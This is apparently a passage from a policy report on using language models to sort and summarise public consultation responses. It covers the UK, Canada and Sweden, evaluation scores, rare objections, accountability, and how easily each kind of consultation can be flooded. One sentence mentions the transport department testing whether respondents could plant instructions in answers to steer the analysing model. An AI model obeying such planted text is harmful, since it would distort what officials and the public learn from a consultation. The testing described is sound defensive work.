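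The 2017 comments were fake because the people named on them had not written or approved them. If a nurse drafts a comment with a chatbot and agrees with every word, the comment is genuine. A ministry should therefore check that the sender exists and approves the text, and not worry much about its style.

Cheaper writing could benefit small organisations. In the earlier example of the credit-scoring rule, a response was worth 0.80 kronor to each borrower (2% of 40 kronor), so a response costing 200,000 kronor would pay off only for a group of at least 250,000 borrowers. If a language model cut the cost to 2,000 kronor, 2,500 borrowers would be enough. A model can also explain a 400-page inquiry report to a volunteer who has only one evening to spend on it.

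But companies have the same tools, and the technical material that makes Wagner's information capture possible now costs almost nothing to produce. A small association could have a model read all of this material, but it would still need someone to judge whether the model's answer was right.

Many respondents may also end up sending the same analysis. If each of the 20 independent reviewers in the earlier example left the reading to one of three models, and each model had the same 10% chance of spotting the flaw, the chance that at least one reviewer would spot it would fall from 88% to 1 − 0.9^3, or 27%. The models may well do better than 10%, but then the ministry can run them itself before sending out the draft. The most useful thing a referral body can add is information that isn't in the draft, such as whether a municipality's software actually keeps the required logs.

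### How well the British tools sort responses

The British government runs about 600 consultations a year, and some draw more than 100,000 responses. Its Incubator for AI, a team in the science department, built a tool called Consult to sort the responses. Consult proposes a list of themes for each question. The policy team edits and approves the list, and a language model then assigns themes from it to each answer.

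The evaluations mostly report an F1 score, which combines recall (the share of the official's themes that the tool found) and precision (the share of the tool's themes that match the official's). If an official assigns themes A and C to an answer and the tool assigns only A, recall is 0.5 and precision is 1. The F1 score is 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), which is 0.67 here, and the evaluators average it over all the answers.

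Makinson, Lowe and colleagues tested the tool on a live Scottish consultation about cosmetic procedures (*Consult Evaluation*, 2025). The UK government reports that the tool then sorted more than 50,000 responses to a review of the water industry in about two hours for £240, and that experts spent 22 hours checking the results (*Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers’ money and delivers greater government efficiency*). In the largest test, 125 people checked 87,738 responses about disability benefits (Incubator for AI, *Consult Evaluation*, 2025).

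| Consultation | Consult compared with reviewers (F1) | Reviewers compared with each other (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| **Cosmetic procedures** | 0.76 | Not measured |
| **Water industry** | 0.79 and 0.82 | 0.74 |
| **Disability benefits, main responses** | 0.82 | 0.71 |
| **Disability benefits, campaign responses, first check** | 0.46 and 0.42 | 0.48 |
| **Disability benefits, campaign responses, second check** | 0.86 | Not measured |

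In the benefits test, Consult's labels matched a reviewer's more closely than two reviewers' labels matched each other. However, the reviewers saw Consult's label first and changed it if they disagreed, taking a median of 19 seconds per response. Some of the agreement probably comes from reviewers leaving a plausible label alone. The score for the campaign responses nearly doubled from one check to the next, which also suggests this.

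The Department for Transport has a similar tool. Its *AI Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT) v1.0 Evaluation* (2025) reports an F1 score of 0.93 when people corrected the tool's labels and 0.75 when they had labelled the answers without seeing the tool's labels. The two tests used different questions, so the tool's influence on the reviewers may not explain the whole gap.

Human reviewers are an imperfect standard too. DSIT's *Consult*, the science department's official record of the tool, describes an early trial in which two policy advisers made procedural errors, such as skipping an answer, on 29 of 1,200 responses. The advisers still matched a senior colleague's choice of themes 70–73% of the time, compared with 62% for the tool.

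### One objection among thousands

These tests suit a consultation in which ministers want to know the most common concerns. A referral on a draft law is meant to find points that deserve an answer even if only one respondent raises them, such as the Bar Association's point about legal privilege.

An average score can't show whether a tool catches such points. If a question has 5,000 answers and the tool gets only the most important one completely wrong, the score falls by at most 1/5,000, or 0.0002. When Incubator for AI checked whether Consult ranked the themes correctly, it left out any theme that appeared in under 5% of answers. Reviewers also found that 4.5% of answers made a substantive point that fitted none of the listed themes. The evaluators took this as a sign that the list was complete enough, which is fair for common themes, but 4.5% is about 3,200 answers.

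The transport department's tool searches for rare but important points, called "golden insights". In live use, 90% of the golden insights on the final list had come from the tool. But the reviewers had worked from the tool's list and a random sample of the responses. If they read 200 out of 15,000 responses, they would have a 1.3% chance of seeing any particular one, so they would seldom notice a rare point that the tool had missed. The stricter blind test covered only main themes, and the tool found 124 of the 165 that people had identified.

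Manual analysis can also miss rare objections. Analysts typically draw up their list of themes from 100 to 200 responses, and departments sometimes read only a sample of the responses to very large consultations. Software that processes every response might find more rare objections than analysts do. A ministry could test this by adding, say, 50 invented legal objections to a real set of responses and counting how many appear in the summary.

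Technical comments raise further problems. DSIT lists specialist and legal language as a risk for Consult. Rangone and Megale (2024), in *AI for regulation and the (EU) regulation of AI*, warn that software which groups parliamentary amendments by wording may put together texts with different effects. Requests that a supervisor "may" or "must" warn a law firm before reading its files differ by only one word. The transport department's live consultations averaged about 40 words per answer, whereas the Swedish responses studied in the 1990s averaged three pages.

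The water review team dealt with this sensibly. Besides running Consult, they read the stakeholders' responses in detail themselves, and these were the responses that most resembled those in a referral.

### Canada's consultation on AI strategy

Canada used language models to analyse a consultation about AI. The industry ministry, ISED, asked the public 26 questions in October 2025 and got 64,600 answers from over 11,300 participants. A task force of 28 experts also wrote 32 reports. According to ISED's *Engagements on Canada's Next AI Strategy* (2026), models from Cohere, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sorted the answers and the reports, and staff reviewed the results at several stages. The ministry put some of the models' wording directly into its report.

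The report says the method placed at least 90% of answers in the right category, so up to 6,460 of the 64,600 could be in the wrong one. It also gives almost no figures for how many people held each view. BetaKit's *We ran the numbers on Canada's AI consultation* counted keywords and found terms for economic benefits in 35.6% of entries and terms for harms in 34.6%. Keywords are a crude measure, because someone who writes "ethical" may be praising a product, but the count at least gives readers a rough idea of how often each subject came up.

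Geist (2026), in *An Illusion of Consensus*, objected to how the ministry had summarised the experts. Some of them wanted regulation quickly, while others warned that broad rules would slow the use of AI and put Canadian firms at a disadvantage. The official summary presented trust and safety as something everybody agreed on. Geist also used AI to summarise the reports, so the comparison is partly between two AI summaries. But a minister needs to hear about a dispute over whether to regulate, and a summary built around common themes tends to leave it out.

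The models may not be to blame for favourable spin, since people put it on things too, as Scassa points out in *Canada's AI Strategy Consultation*. Scassa worries that a technical description of the method makes the result look more objective than it is. No method of analysis could have recovered the views of the civil society groups that boycotted the consultation, partly because of its short deadline, and set up their own.

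### Who answers for the summary

Formally, people remain responsible. The Department for Transport states that the human decision-maker is accountable for any resulting policy, and Consult has a named senior owner. According to its official record, the tool has no appeals process because it makes no decisions. Each department handles complaints about its own consultation.

An official can't take much responsibility for an objection they never saw because the software misfiled it, and the respondent won't know about the error. BetaNews' *UK government uses AI 'Humphrey' tool to review consultation responses* reported a plan to use Consult on major consultations without officials reviewing every response individually. English courts can overturn a decision if the authority did not conscientiously consider the responses. In May 2025, DSIT was still working out with lawyers how to use AI while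 ensuring that all responses were properly read.

Publishing the responses lets outsiders check a ministry's summary of them. Geist and BetaKit could check the Canadian summary only because the ministry had released the experts' reports and the public's answers. Scassa thinks such releases should become standard practice. Swedish bills also make errors easier to spot because they name the referral bodies beside each proposal. If a ministry's software misreports what Svenska kraftnät said about a definition, someone at Svenska kraftnät will probably notice. The ministry could catch such errors before the bill is final by sending each body the summary of its response and allowing a week for corrections.

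### Open dockets and invited lists

A consultation sent to a named list of bodies is much harder to flood with AI-written responses than one open to anyone. The Swedish ministry wrote to 146 bodies about the AI Act, so it knows who should be answering and can call them if a response looks odd. An impostor would have to pass for the data protection authority or Ericsson, and the real organisation would soon find out. The transport department is testing whether respondents could plant instructions in an answer to influence the model that analyses it. Signed answers discourage this too, because a trade association that did it would risk its standing with the ministry.

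The list limits who can respond, but not how much they send. Rangone and Megale mention two Italian senators, both entitled to propose amendments, who used an algorithm to submit 82 million of them. An invited company could similarly attach thousands of pages of machine-written analysis, so a ministry would be wise to set a page limit and move anything beyond it to an annex that it need not answer. Companies could also write responses for several friendly associations on the list, so that the ministry would receive the same opinion several times under genuine signatures.

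A ministry could still be flooded with uninvited responses. Officials would then be tempted to read the invited responses carefully and leave the rest to software. This would save officials time but disadvantage people who are not on the list, such as patients and benefit claimants, whose letters would be the hardest to tell from machine-written ones. Before relying on the list as a filter, a ministry should add groups that represent these people and have someone read any uninvited response whose sender it can confirm.

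### Which stages would get shorter

AI saves the most time in large open consultations. Google, which supplies the transport department's models, says sorting responses by hand used to take several months. The department estimates that its tool saves 50–70% of the cost and time of responding to a medium-sized consultation, which it defines as about 15,000 responses. People still design the questions, check the themes and write the report. Canada's ministry said its analysis was months faster than traditional methods, but the results came out about three months after the consultation closed.

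A Swedish referral produces much less material to sort. If all 213 bodies on the cybersecurity list had each sent three pages, the ministry would have had about 640 pages to read, roughly a week's work for one official. Reading the responses can therefore account for very little of the 499 days between the comment deadline and the bill.

Faster drafting might save more time. Rangone and Megale describe software that can already compare a national law with the EU law it implements and show where they differ. This might have caught the mismatches between the Swedish police bill and the AI Act before the referral began. Quickly drafted laws still need careful reading, though. Rangone and Megale also mention that the city council of Porto Alegre, Brazil, approved an ordinance without knowing that ChatGPT had written it.

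Other stages would take about as long as before. A municipality can draft its response in an hour, but it still has to ask its software supplier what the system records, and its politicians may have to meet to approve the text. Associations have to get their members to agree. In the ministry, someone has to choose between respondents who want opposite things, and the coalition parties have to accept the choice. Judges will want time to review the bill, and opponents in Switzerland will still have 100 days to collect signatures.

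Cheaper analysis may also lead to more consultations. A ministry that can process responses in an afternoon has less reason to combine its questions into one round. DSIT counts more consultations as a benefit, but referral bodies that already struggle with parallel bills, as Sweden's Chancellor of Justice did, might disagree. Incubator for AI's *Processing consultation responses to support policymaking* says that the team is testing Consult on a small number of live consultations, can't take on new ones, and plans a wider release in 2027.
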